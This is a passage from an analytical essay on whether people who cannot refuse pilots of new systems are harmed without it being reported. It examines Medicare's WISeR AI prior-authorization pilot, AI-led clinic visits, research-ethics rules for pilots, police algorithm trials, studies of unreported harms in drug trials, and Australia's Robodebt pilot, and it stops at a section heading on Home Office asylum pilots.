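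CMS wants a decision within three days in most cases, but the records obtained by EFF include a request that waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports on letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors within the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February. CMS had learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by the end of that month. The New Jersey company took "full responsibility" for its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews.

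Hospitals in Washington also reported long delays. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes WISeR, published an April 2026 survey of 16 of them. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports that waits grew from about two weeks to between four and eight. Its text describes these as waits for approval, but its table describes them as the time to complete the procedure, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The hospitals also have an interest in the outcome, since WISeR takes up staff time and reduces their income. But CMS's own letters confirm that the contractors were falling behind.

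It is harder to tell how many patients WISeR has wrongly refused. Two contractors turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Some of those patients may be better off, because CMS set up WISeR to prevent treatments that don't help and may injure people. But others were worse off, including Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, who could hardly leave the house while he waited for an injection for severe back pain. His request was refused on 4 March and approved on 30 March, after his doctor had appealed.

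Someone independent would have to recheck a sample of the files to separate good refusals from bad ones. CMS has promised to audit the contractors, cut the pay of those with poor scores (by only 5 to 10%, according to EFF) and pay nothing for refusals that patients overturn on appeal. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that a group of Democrats in Congress was still pressing CMS for more data in June. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost treatment they needed, or how individual patients fared.

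WISeR may expand before its effects are known. CMS has said it may add regions and services in later years, and a planning document from June 2025 mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. Congress may also end the program, though a Senate attempt to repeal it failed 46 to 50 in July. A House committee voted to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled.

### AI-led visits in California

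Akido, a health company that started in California, uses its ScopeAI system to lead medical visits. Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* describes how these visits work. A medical assistant or community health worker sits with the patient and follows ScopeAI's prompts. The system adapts its prompts to the patient's answers, then writes a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and the reasons for both. A licensed clinician reviews every recommendation before it takes effect, and can supervise a team of assistants at once.

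Akido presents this as selection by need. It aims to expand access to care "particularly for vulnerable and underserved populations", in the words of SiliconANGLE (2025), and its street medicine teams treat people who live in encampments. In MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics*, Akido street doctor Jocelyn Dee says ScopeAI gets to the real problem quickly when a patient has no medical chart or address and must be assessed from scratch, often with no privacy and little time. Dee works for the company, but the argument is reasonable. For someone who would otherwise see no doctor for months, a supervised AI visit could easily be an improvement.

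The same shortage of doctors makes the offer hard to turn down. Someone who lives in a tent and can reach only one medical team risks going without care by refusing ScopeAI, unless the team also offers ordinary visits. Akido gains too. Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI* credits the system with quadrupling the number of patients a doctor can see in a day. The patients who most need care are also the least able to refuse the tool, so the company's choice of patients can't show which of the two mattered more, but its treatment of them might. A developer that chose patients for their need should be able to show that they do better than similar patients without the tool, and that result would be stronger evidence than any mission statement.

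It also isn't clear that poor patients went first. Akido's first AI-run visit was a cardiology visit at one of its Southern California clinics in 2024, and other specialties followed. By July 2026 the company had announced an expansion to 100 clinics and 1 million patients in California, New York City and Rhode Island, according to *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026). If well-insured patients in those clinics get the same kind of visit, Akido is not trying ScopeAI only on people with no alternative. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore weaker here than the street medicine program alone would suggest.

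### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 is closest to right for public services. An agency that changes how it handles claims usually changes it for everyone in an office, region or state, because running two systems side by side is expensive, and the people there can't take their claims to a competitor. This is true of WISeR's patients and of the people whose cases Britain's asylum service has used to try out AI tools. CMS had good reasons for choosing the states it did, but patients there still can't take their claims elsewhere.

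In health care, the people who go first sometimes, but not always, have few alternatives. American Phase I trials draw on people who need the money, and AI-led visits can reach patients who have few other options. But Swedish trials recruit without relying heavily on the unemployed, and patients in Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions can still go to a doctor instead. The pattern does not hold for consumer agents such as Operator and Claude for Chrome, whose first users paid for access and could stop at any time.

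Five AI releases are too few to show how common captive groups are. The list could easily understate their number, because all five releases attracted attention, whereas a council that quietly installs a new claims tool may never appear in the news. The answer also depends on whether one counts releases or people. Products for willing customers may well make up most releases, but WISeR alone may affect the treatment of about 150,000 patients a year, which would outweigh 150 pilots the size of the one for Claude for Chrome.

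## Consent, notice and the ability to leave

The other half of premise 1 is that early users cannot refuse. This is rarely a yes-or-no question, because people can know about a pilot without having agreed to it, or agree to it without being able to leave later.

### From notice to costless exit

Notice means that people know they are in a pilot. The housing claimants have it, because each gets a letter about the assistant, but nobody asks whether they agree. The asylum seekers whose cases Britain used to try out AI tools did not even get a letter.

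Consent means agreeing after learning what is involved, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can reverse the decision. The six volunteers who received the antibody in London in 2006 had consented and were free to withdraw, but withdrawing couldn't remove the drug from their blood. Similarly, a claimant who agrees to the assistant and withdraws in week six still has the debt from week five.

An opt-out lets people decline or leave, but its usefulness depends on what they lose by using it. Suppose the agency adds a box to its letter, and claimants who tick it get a caseworker who doesn't use the assistant but wait six weeks for a decision instead of two. Someone whose rent is due on the first of the month can't wait that long. The ethicist Kane (2026) describes a similar problem with consumer technology in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* People who don't want companies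 to collect their data can give up their smartphones, but they may then lose touch with their community.

People can leave freely when all they lose is the new tool. The first users of Claude for Chrome could stop using the agent and keep their subscription, and they also had notice and gave consent.

People can also be free to leave a rollout without having been told they are in one. Someone in a random app rollout can delete the app in seconds, but doesn't know that their version differs from their neighbour's. They can't avoid a risk they haven't heard of, though they can leave once something goes wrong.

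### What makes a person captive

Research rules have traditionally protected people by listing vulnerable groups, such as children and prisoners. The philosopher Kipnis, in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, argues that such lists don't explain what the groups have in common or what a researcher should do about it. He starts from the idea that consent can make a wrongful act permissible. Taking my lawnmower would be theft, for example, unless I told you that you could. He calls research subjects vulnerable when their circumstances cast doubt on whether their "yes" has that effect. He identifies six types of vulnerability, each with its own question.

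| Type | Kipnis's question, shortened | How it could arise in a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Can the person think through the decision? | The letter about the assistant is in a language the claimant reads poorly |
| Juridic | Is the person under the authority of someone who may want them to take part? | A prison tries out a tool on its inmates |
| Deferential | Does the person tend to go along with others despite being unwilling? | A patient doesn't like to contradict the doctor who suggests an AI-led visit |
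| Medical | Did researchers choose the person partly for a serious condition with no satisfactory remedy? | A patient with incurable cancer tries an experimental drug |
| Allocational | Does the person lack important goods that taking part will bring? | A Phase I volunteer needs the money for rent |
| Infrastructural | Does the setting have the integrity and resources to manage the study? | Nobody answers the complaints line |

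Only some of the people in the table are captive. The deferential patient would lose nothing by refusing and might do so if someone other than the doctor asked. A translation would solve the problem with the letter. But the cancer patient may have no other chance of treatment, and a prisoner may fear the consequences of refusing. Better wording doesn't help people who would lose something they need by refusing, because they can refuse freely only if they can get it another way.

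The housing claimants don't quite fit the allocational type, which concerns goods that people gain by taking part. They were already entitled to their payments when the agency made the pilot the only way to get them. Unlike a Phase I volunteer, who is no poorer after refusing, a claimant who refuses may lose their home. The *Belmont Report* treats a threat to withdraw health services that a person is entitled to as undue influence. The benefits agency made no threat, but claimants faced a similar choice between joining the pilot and losing their payments.

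Kipnis argues that consent can be valid even when a person has no good alternative. A patient with a deadly infection has little choice about taking antibiotics, yet the consent is valid and the doctor can send a bill. If the doctor charges an outrageous price, the wrong is exploitation. So when people have few options, he would look at whether the terms are fair, for example whether injured subjects get free treatment.

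He also warns against protecting people by excluding them. During the early trials of HIV drugs, rules meant to protect prisoners kept them from the only treatments that offered any hope. Banning captive users from every pilot could cause similar harm, since a benefits tool that works would help people who depend on benefits.

### Why many pilots don't count as research

A drug company needs consent from its volunteers, but a benefits agency usually doesn't need it from its claimants, even though both are finding out how something new affects people. In the United States, much of the difference comes from how the law separates research from practice.

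The *Belmont Report* defines practice as interventions designed solely to help a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A procedure can be new and untested without being research. The report still calls for radically new procedures to be formally studied early on, and for review of any activity with an element of research. A footnote leaves the question of social experiments to a successor body.

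The binding regulation, known as the Common Rule, mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, and it also defines research by whether the work is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An agency that only wants to know whether a tool works in its own offices can therefore argue that it isn't doing research. The benefits agency would look like a researcher if it assigned claimants at random to the assistant or to ordinary caseworkers and planned to publish the findings. Switching one office to the tool and counting complaints would look like routine operations and get less scrutiny, even though this approach is less careful and exposes claimants to the same risk.

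Section 46.104(d)(5) of the rule exempts federal research and demonstration projects that study public benefit or service programs, including the procedures for obtaining benefits and possible changes to payments. The agency must list each project publicly before it starts. The exemption expressly includes projects under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which CMS uses to run WISeR. CMS can therefore study patients in six states without their consent or an ethics committee's approval.

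The exemption originated in a lawsuit. In the 1970s Georgia got federal permission to experiment with charging fees for some services to patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Patients sued, and in *Crane v. Mathews* (1976) a federal court held that the health department's rules on human subjects applied, so a review board had to consider the risks. In 1983 the department exempted such projects from those rules.

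*Beno v. Shalala* (1994) concerned a California experiment that cut welfare payments almost everywhere in the state, partly to see whether lower benefits would push people into work. The state kept about 5,000 families on the old terms for comparison. A federal appeals court sent the experiment's approval back to the health secretary because the record didn't show that she had properly considered the objections, including the objection that the cuts also affected people who could not work.

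The court demanded better reasons from the secretary but didn't make the experiment depend on the families' consent. Congress has also barred the health department from funding an experiment without participants' written consent if the secretary or a court finds that it endangers their physical, mental or emotional well-being. A wrong benefit payment could endanger a participant's well-being, but the rule requires consent only if someone persuades the secretary or a court of the danger.

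### The American rule for AI pilots

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies that use AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to decide on benefits, asylum risk assessments or care under public insurance. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, give people access to human review and appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

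Pilots are exempt from these minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- "When possible", people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

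A twelve-week trial in one benefits office would easily count as limited, but a six-year program in six states, like WISeR, probably would not. The opt-out condition is weak because an agency can argue that it isn't possible to run two systems side by side. It can also argue that only the caseworker interacts with the assistant, since the claimant hands in a payslip and receives a letter. Under that second argument, the caseworker may have a right to leave the pilot while the claimant has none.

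The exemption can also remove channels that reveal harm, even though pilots exist partly to find it. Claimants keep any legal rights of appeal they already had, and a conscientious agency would still keep a feedback line open. But outsiders may find this hard to check, because a pilot's certification need only go into the agency's own central record, whereas agencies must publish a summary of every waiver they grant from the minimum practices.

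### The European rule

The EU instead distinguishes tests by whether they take place in real-world conditions. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company may test a high-risk AI system on real cases before launch if it follows an approved plan. The test may last six months, with one possible six-month extension, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. AI that helps decide who gets public benefits generally counts as high-risk.

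The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires freely given, informed consent from test subjects before they take part. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without detriment and without giving reasons, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*, a summary for compliance staff. If the invented agency were testing its assistant under these rules, it would have to keep another way of handling claims, and the six-week wait for people who opted out would be hard to defend.

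The European Commission's *Recital 141* lets police test an AI system on someone without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on that person, so an officer couldn't use the result against them.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) extends Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in cars, trains, aircraft and machinery. The new testing rules start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

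Article 60a keeps the requirement for consent and the right to withdraw, but it drops the condition that decisions must be reversible. This makes sense for a car, which can't undo a turn, but is less reassuring for people nearby. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. A pedestrian crossing the road does not really do that, so these rules probably would not have required Elaine Herzberg's consent either. She would have depended on the general duty to protect health and safety.

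A larger gap is that Articles 60 and 61 apply only before a system goes on the market or into service. An agency that puts an assistant into service in one office and adds others later is rolling it out, so the rules on consent to testing no longer apply. Claimants then depend on the Act's ordinary duties for high-risk systems, which include telling people that such a system is helping to decide their case. The Omnibus postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for benefits systems and most others of that kind. Until then, an agency may owe people less under the Act if it starts with a partial launch instead of a test.

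### Should police trials count as experiments?

People on whom police try out new tools may have the least chance of opting out. Law professor Joh (2025) argues in *Police Technology Experiments* that when a police department uses an unproven algorithm on residents to see whether it works, it is experimenting on human subjects and should meet some of the standards for such experiments.

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago police gave everyone they had arrested within a four-year period a score meant to predict whether they would shoot someone or be shot. Nobody had agreed to be scored, and an arrest could raise a person's score even if it never led to a charge. High scorers could get a home visit from an officer with a warning letter and, in theory, an offer of social services. In 2016, 26 people with scores attended a meeting about such services, while police arrested 280. An evaluation of the 2013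 pilot found no sign that it had reduced gun violence. The department still went through four more versions, and nobody evaluated them.

A Los Angeles program called LASER ranked "chronic offenders" by points, including one for each recent contact with the police. Officers could therefore raise a man's score by stopping him again, and one officer described planning to do that. People on the list couldn't leave it, and being on it drew police attention that produced more evidence against them.

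Joh's third case is less convincing. Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts from microphones that listen for gunshots and found evidence of a gun crime 9.1% of the time. She concludes that the system failed to address gun violence. Most responses did turn up nothing, and each one sent officers into a neighbourhood expecting a gunman. But a shot can leave no evidence behind, and the figure doesn't measure whether shootings fell. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar areas without microphones, the kind of study she wants police to design in advance.

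Joh proposes that each trial begin with a review of whether testing on the public is justified, with particular care for vulnerable communities. The police department would then write a hypothesis and a protocol, collect data, evaluate the results and end any trial that fails. She doesn't require individual consent. That is sensible because few people would agree to let the police rank them as dangerous. Her rules would probably have ended Chicago's list after the first evaluation.

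The main objection is that research rules would stall ordinary improvement. Organisations change forms, software and procedures all the time, usually without being certain the changes will help. If each change needed a committee's approval, many would come late or not at all, and people would keep suffering from the old system's mistakes.

In 2006 researchers reported that a package of safety measures, including a checklist for inserting catheters, had sharply reduced bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units. The next year the federal office that protects research subjects found that the project should have had fuller ethical review, and the investigation interrupted the work. After protests from doctors, the office announced in 2008 that the hospitals could keep using the checklist and measuring infections without that review.

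The checklist shows that review can do more harm than good when the new practice is low-risk and the old one is killing people. That reasoning doesn't apply to a list that sends police to someone's door, or to an assistant that can cut a family's rent money while caseworkers are still able to do the job. Joh's definition of an experiment covers trivial changes as well as dangerous ones, so her proposal needs a threshold. A reasonable one would require review when a mistake could make someone lose their liberty, health or income and they can't easily leave. A new layout for the agency's website would not need review.

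### What departures reveal

Customers who leave also alert a company to falling quality, even if they never complain, as the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

Suppose a company tests a photo app on 1,000 people who can cancel at any time. Over the test, 3% of the people it doesn't harm cancel for ordinary reasons, such as boredom. Among those whose pictures it deletes, 40% cancel. If H people suffer harm, the expected number of cancellations is:

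0.40 × H + 0.03 × (1,000 − H) = 30 + 0.37 × H

The benefits agency also has 1,000 people in its pilot. About 1% drop out because they move away or no longer need the payment. The rate is the same among people the assistant has harmed, because they would lose the rest of their benefits if they left.

| People harmed | Photo app: leave | Photo app: stay | Benefits pilot: leave | Benefits pilot: stay |
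|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 97.0% | 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 67 | 93.3% | 10 | 99.0% |
| 200 | 104 | 89.6% | 10 | 99.0% |

If the app company knows the two cancellation rates from earlier versions, it can estimate from 67 departures that about 100 people were harmed. The agency can't, because its departure figure is the same whether the assistant harmed nobody or one claimant in five. Its retention rate is higher than the app's in every row but doesn't measure satisfaction. Usage figures don't measure it either, because the assistant handles every claim in the office whatever the claimants think of it.

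Real departures are harder to interpret. People cancel because of the price, or before they notice that anything is missing, and they seldom give a reason. A company would need a comparison group on the old version to tell whether 67 cancellations is a lot. Still, an agency could get a similar signal by letting claimants switch back to a caseworker without delay and counting how many do. But it would have to pay to run both systems, and people who hadn't noticed the mistake in their payment would have no reason to switch.

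Free exit can also distort the record. If the app harms 100 people and 40 of them leave, a survey of the remaining 933 users will find at most 60 who were harmed, or 6.4%, although the true rate was 10%. In the benefits pilot, 99 of the 100 harmed claimants remain in a pool of 990, so a survey could find the full 10%. The agency has their addresses and can ask them all, but the answers will be accurate only if claimants know that something went wrong and are willing to tell the office that pays them.

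## Why harmed people may not report it

A claimant who is left without enough money for rent has a strong reason to complain but may be afraid to. Premise 2 is that people who cannot refuse a pilot report fewer of their harms than others would, or that nobody asks them about those harms. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI, from drug trials, public complaint lines and an Australian welfare pilot.

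### Four steps from harm to record

Before a harm enters the records, the person harmed has to notice it, trace it to the system, report it, and find someone who will listen and write it down. To trace it, they only have to suspect a mistake; they don't need to understand software. The woman in the benefits pilot assumed the rules had changed, so she never phoned.

Each step loses some people. Suppose 80% of harmed claimants notice that their payment is wrong, half of those suspect a mistake, half of those phone, and the agency accepts 80% of the calls as valid. The share of harms that reach the log is:

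0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

If everyone who suspected a mistake phoned, the share of harmed people who report would only double, to 32%. A better complaints line would not help people who blame the rules rather than a mistake.

People who are short of money will notice a missing £150 sooner than others, but they may not be able to spend a morning on hold, or may worry that a complaint will delay the next payment. Language can get in the way at every step. A claimant who can't read the letter can't check the sum or learn that the office has a new tool, and has to explain the problem to staff who speak another language. Fear mainly affects the decision to report. An asylum seeker may believe that complaining will count against them, whether or not it could. Dependence can also make people less likely to be heard, because staff who suspect claimants of cheating may take their complaints less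 seriously.

### An illness that a family couldn't explain

*Stories like ours continue* (Sambath and Kosalram, 2025) contains some of the most detailed accounts of hidden harm, from rural Telangana in southern India. It draws on interviews with three men who had stopped taking part in drug trials, the mother of one of them, and relatives of two other volunteers who had died.

One of the men had joined about 28 trials between 2015 and 2018. He told his mother he had a week's job in the city and tore up the trial papers before he got home. On the train back from a study of what he called a "mental" drug, he began to hear voices. His family thought a demon had possessed him. For two months his mother took him to shrines and tried traditional remedies, until the family found an identity card from the laboratory. She then went there to ask for compensation, and he eventually got treatment at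 a government hospital.

One trial participant's symptoms were obvious, but his family couldn't trace them to the trials because he had hidden his participation. He did so partly out of shame, since neighbours looked down on people who sold the use of their bodies. India guarantees free treatment for trial injuries, but that is of little use to a family that doesn't know there was a trial.

Money also kept some men quiet during clinical trials. One man put up with fever, headache and body pain to collect 24,000 rupees, although many others had dropped out of the study. Another considered leaving a study because of severe side effects but stayed for the pay.

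The men also lied to get into trials. The first man concealed recurring headaches and mild high blood pressure at screening. Such lies can distort the record in either direction. If he reports a headache during the trial, the staff may list an old complaint as a side effect, making the drug look more dangerous than it is.

These six interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found the first family through news reports of a death and the others through personal contacts, so they were likely to meet people who had come to harm. They also had no medical proof that the trials caused the illnesses.

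Volunteers who hide nothing may still differ in what they notice or think worth mentioning. Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek (2024) point out in *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* that healthy volunteers tend to be less anxious and more outgoing than the general population. A few small studies suggest that less anxious people report fewer side effects. Nobody has established whether calm people overlook real symptoms or anxious people report symptoms that the drug didn't cause. If calm people do overlook symptoms, a beta program full of confident volunteers could miss harms too, even though they are all free to leave.

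### Would paid volunteers hide a symptom?

A Phase I clinic may send a volunteer home for having a symptom, and the volunteer may then lose some pay. Researchers have long worried that volunteers who need the money don't report their symptoms. McManus and Fisher (2018) asked 131 healthy volunteers in the United States how they decided what to report.

The volunteers gave reasons related to money, their own health, and the accuracy of the trial's results. Many weighed these case by case. They also considered clinic policies, staff behaviour, and their own and others' past experiences of reporting. In most cases they were willing to give up full payment if they believed silence would endanger them or spoil the research.

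This counts against the simple version of premise 2. Many American Phase I volunteers need the money, yet most of those interviewed did not put it first. However, people may overstate their honesty to an interviewer, and McManus and Fisher had no separate record of symptoms to check the answers against.

Their finding also holds only if the volunteer believes the symptom matters, which a single volunteer is badly placed to judge. A mild headache seems trivial to the person who has it, but if six out of eight people on the same dose have one, the investigators need to know. Honest volunteers could hide a pattern like this by each leaving out a symptom that seemed minor.

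*Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized experiment on whether payment makes people lie. The researchers offered 2,275 American adults $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute online survey about vaccines. Some groups qualified only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. A control group got $5 whatever they said about flu vaccines, so they had no reason to lie.

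The researchers couldn't check anyone's medical records, but they didn't need to. Since they had assigned people at random, the true vaccination rate should have been about the same in every group. In the control group 52.2% reported a recent flu vaccine. Among people who needed one to earn $5, 63.1% did. The extra 10.9 percentage points must have come from the 47.8% who had not been vaccinated, so the share of ineligible people who lied was about:

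(63.1 − 52.2) ÷ (100 − 52.2) = 22.8%

| Payment | Unvaccinated people who claimed a vaccine | Vaccinated people who denied one |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| $10 | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| $20 | 20.7% | 10.5% |

Higher payments did not produce more lying. The control group's answers are more useful for designing a pilot, because that group was also paid. Making the payment depend on the answer encouraged lying. A clinic creates the same incentive when it cuts the pay of volunteers who report a symptom, and it could remove that incentive by paying them in full when it sends them home. A few people might then invent a symptom to leave early, but false reports are easier to catch than unreported symptoms because the clinic can examine anyone who complains.

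The experiment tested lies about eligibility, not about harm. Lying about a flu vaccine in a survey endangers nobody, but hiding chest pain during a drug trial could kill the participant. Also, $20 is far less than the few thousand dollars a long trial can pay, so the flat trend may not continue at that level. The results are compatible with what McManus and Fisher heard, because people may lie to get into a study and still speak up when they feel ill.

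### What happens when someone asks

Trial staff can also get more reports by seeing people more often. *We have to amplify what we saw at EBOVAC* (Lemey, Larivière and colleagues, 2025) is a study of an Ebola vaccine trial in Boende, a remote area of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 698 participants were health workers and front-line volunteers, such as Red Cross first-aiders. In the trial's final year, the team introduced a formal policy of treating participants' medical problems or helping with the bills, whether or not the vaccine had caused the problem.

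The trial randomly assigned people to two arms, with more scheduled visits in arm 2. Among participants still enrolled in the final year, 65% of those in arm 2 had reported at least one adverse event, compared with 48% in arm 1. Lemey and colleagues think the extra visits probably explain the difference.

If the visits explain the whole gap, about a quarter of the people in arm 1 who would have reported something under the fuller schedule never did. They had medical experience and could get help with their bills by reporting a problem, and housing claimants have neither advantage. But the arms also differed in their booster vaccinations, so some of the additional reports may have been reactions to the vaccine, and it's impossible to tell from these figures how many.

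The trial supports the second half of premise 2, that nobody asks, better than the first half. More contact seems to produce more reports, even from people who are willing to talk. The benefits agency could try this cheaply by phoning each claimant in weeks four and eight to ask whether the last payment looked right. The calls would help claimants who had noticed a shortfall but assumed it was due to new rules.

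### Who complains to public bodies

Public agencies often rely on complaints to decide where to look for problems, so researchers have tried to work out whether a neighbourhood that files few complaints has few problems or is just less likely to report them.

When consumer protection agencies take a dishonest company to court, they often obtain records of the customers it cheated. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, used such records to compare where victims lived with where complaints came from. Compared with mostly white areas, areas with large Black and Hispanic populations produced fewer complaints per victim, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would underestimate fraud there.

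City hotlines have no list of the people affected by a fallen branch, because the city doesn't know about the branch until someone reports it. Zhi Liu and Nikhil Garg solved this problem in *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) by counting duplicate reports. The first call establishes that the branch exists, and later calls, made while it is still there, show how readily people in that area report such problems.

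Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported branches, and each branch stays in place for 10 days after the first call, which makes 1,000 branch-days in each neighbourhood. If residents of the first neighbourhood make 200 duplicate calls in that time, their reporting rate is 0.2 calls per branch per day. If residents of the second make 50, their rate is 0.05. When calls arrive at random, the average wait for a first call is one divided by the rate.

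| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate calls | 200 | 50 |
| Calls per branch per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for the first call | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance that nobody calls within 10 days | 14% | 61% |

The last row comes from the formula e^(−rate × days). If someone drags branches away after 10 days, the city never hears about most of those in the second neighbourhood. The method assumes that people keep calling at the same rate after the first report. If residents can see online that somebody has already called, they may not call, and the estimate will be too low.

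Liu and Garg applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department. They found substantial differences in reporting between neighbourhoods, some linked to income and education, even for problems of similar kind and severity.

Both studies compare areas, so neither proves that a poorer or less educated individual is less likely to complain. They also don't isolate the effect of being unable to leave. Everyone in New York has the same parks department and can't switch to another, yet some neighbourhoods report much more than others. Time, trust and knowing whom to call may matter as much as the ability to leave.

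Only one household receives each wrong payment, so duplicate reports won't help the benefits agency directly. But software tends to repeat its mistakes. Once the man in week three has phoned about his fortnightly wage, the agency can search its files for every claimant with a fortnightly payslip and recheck their payments. If it finds 15 people with the same mistake and only 3 of them are in the log, the reporting rate for that mistake is 20%. Rates for other mistakes may differ, since people notice a halved payment sooner than one that is £5 short.

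### The Robodebt pilot

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services piloted a method of finding people who had been overpaid welfare. The program that followed, known as Robodebt, used automated data-matching and simple arithmetic rather than AI, but its pilot is a well-documented case of officials misreading silence.

The department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. Australian law bases benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The program divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. His annual income of $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits.

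Officials had previously used averaging only as a last resort. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how a compliance officer would ask the person for payslips and, if none came, generally write to the employer. The new program left the person to find the payslips, some of which were about five years old. If the person didn't reply, the department averaged the income and raised a debt.

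The Robodebt pilot covered 1,000 people. According to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*, a departmental brief showed that 58% of those who got a letter did not respond. In a May 2015 email, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, described the thinking that people who didn't make contact were "satisfied with the information in the letter". The department would therefore calculate their debts.

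Ryman later told a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, that there could have been several reasons for not replying, including that the letter never arrived. The department had ways of telling these reasons apart:

| Why someone might not reply | How the department could have checked |
|---|---|
| They agreed that they owed the money | Ask employers for fortnightly pay records and recalculate the debt |
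| The letter went to an old address | Compare reply rates for current and former recipients |
| They had no payslips left, or couldn't use the website | Phone a random sample of those who hadn't replied |
| They didn't know what silence would lead to | Send half the group a clearer letter and compare replies |

Asking employers would have been the most informative check, because it tests the debt itself and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. But the department wanted to save money by dropping that step.

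The Canberra Times reports that the letters at first had no phone number and directed people to a website. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen. Meers and colleagues found no clear explanation in the national rollout that the department would average a person's income if they left their fortnightly income blank, or that this could change the debt. Many former recipients never received the notice because they had had no reason to keep their address up to date with the department. Complaints to the Ombudsman showed that even well-educated people struggled to understand what the department wanted.

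The royal commission called the pilot's results "alarming", according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's selection from the report. The commission reasoned that if the program produced the same results at full scale, 60% of its planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong because they were based on averaging. That is close to the share of people who hadn't replied. The department went ahead with the program even though it had the same information.

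The full program started in July 2016. Officers had previously managed about 20,000 reviews a year, and the new system generated about 20,000 letters a week. The department could add a 10% penalty to a debt, take money from current benefits or tax refunds, and use debt collectors. The program also covered people who had left the benefits system years earlier.

Many of them did complain. By December 2016 the program was under heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman's office had seen a spike in complaints about welfare debts. This is evidence against the idea that dependent people don't report harm, but the rollout was so much larger than the pilot that even a low reporting rate would have produced many complaints. The 58% figure doesn't settle the question either, because the department sent no comparable letters to people who had never needed benefits.

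Complaints about Robodebt were mostly ignored. Mulgan (2024) writes in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that the department discouraged contact through complex procedures and staff shortages, and answered individual complaints by repeating its own positive account of the program. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The royal commission found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but not to a review of the system.

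A complaint that reaches an independent watchdog can still fail if officials mislead the watchdog. The Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, one of the officials involved, had intentionally misled that investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

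The program ended in late 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people be able to deal with the welfare agency online, by phone or in person, and that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to get it reviewed.

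The New Daily (2019) quotes a November 2019 email to the department's staff about the change. From then on, the department would look for more information before deciding whether there was a debt, "even if someone does not respond". Its compliance officers had generally done this before the pilot.

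## When feedback comes from operators and enthusiasts

Asking about harm works only if the organisation asks the people who might have suffered it, but it often asks whoever is easiest to reach. A public agency can survey its own caseworkers in an afternoon, and a software company can call on thousands of users who enjoy trying new things. Both groups may answer honestly and still give the wrong impression, because the harm can fall on someone else or take a form they don't notice.

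### The Home Office's asylum pilots

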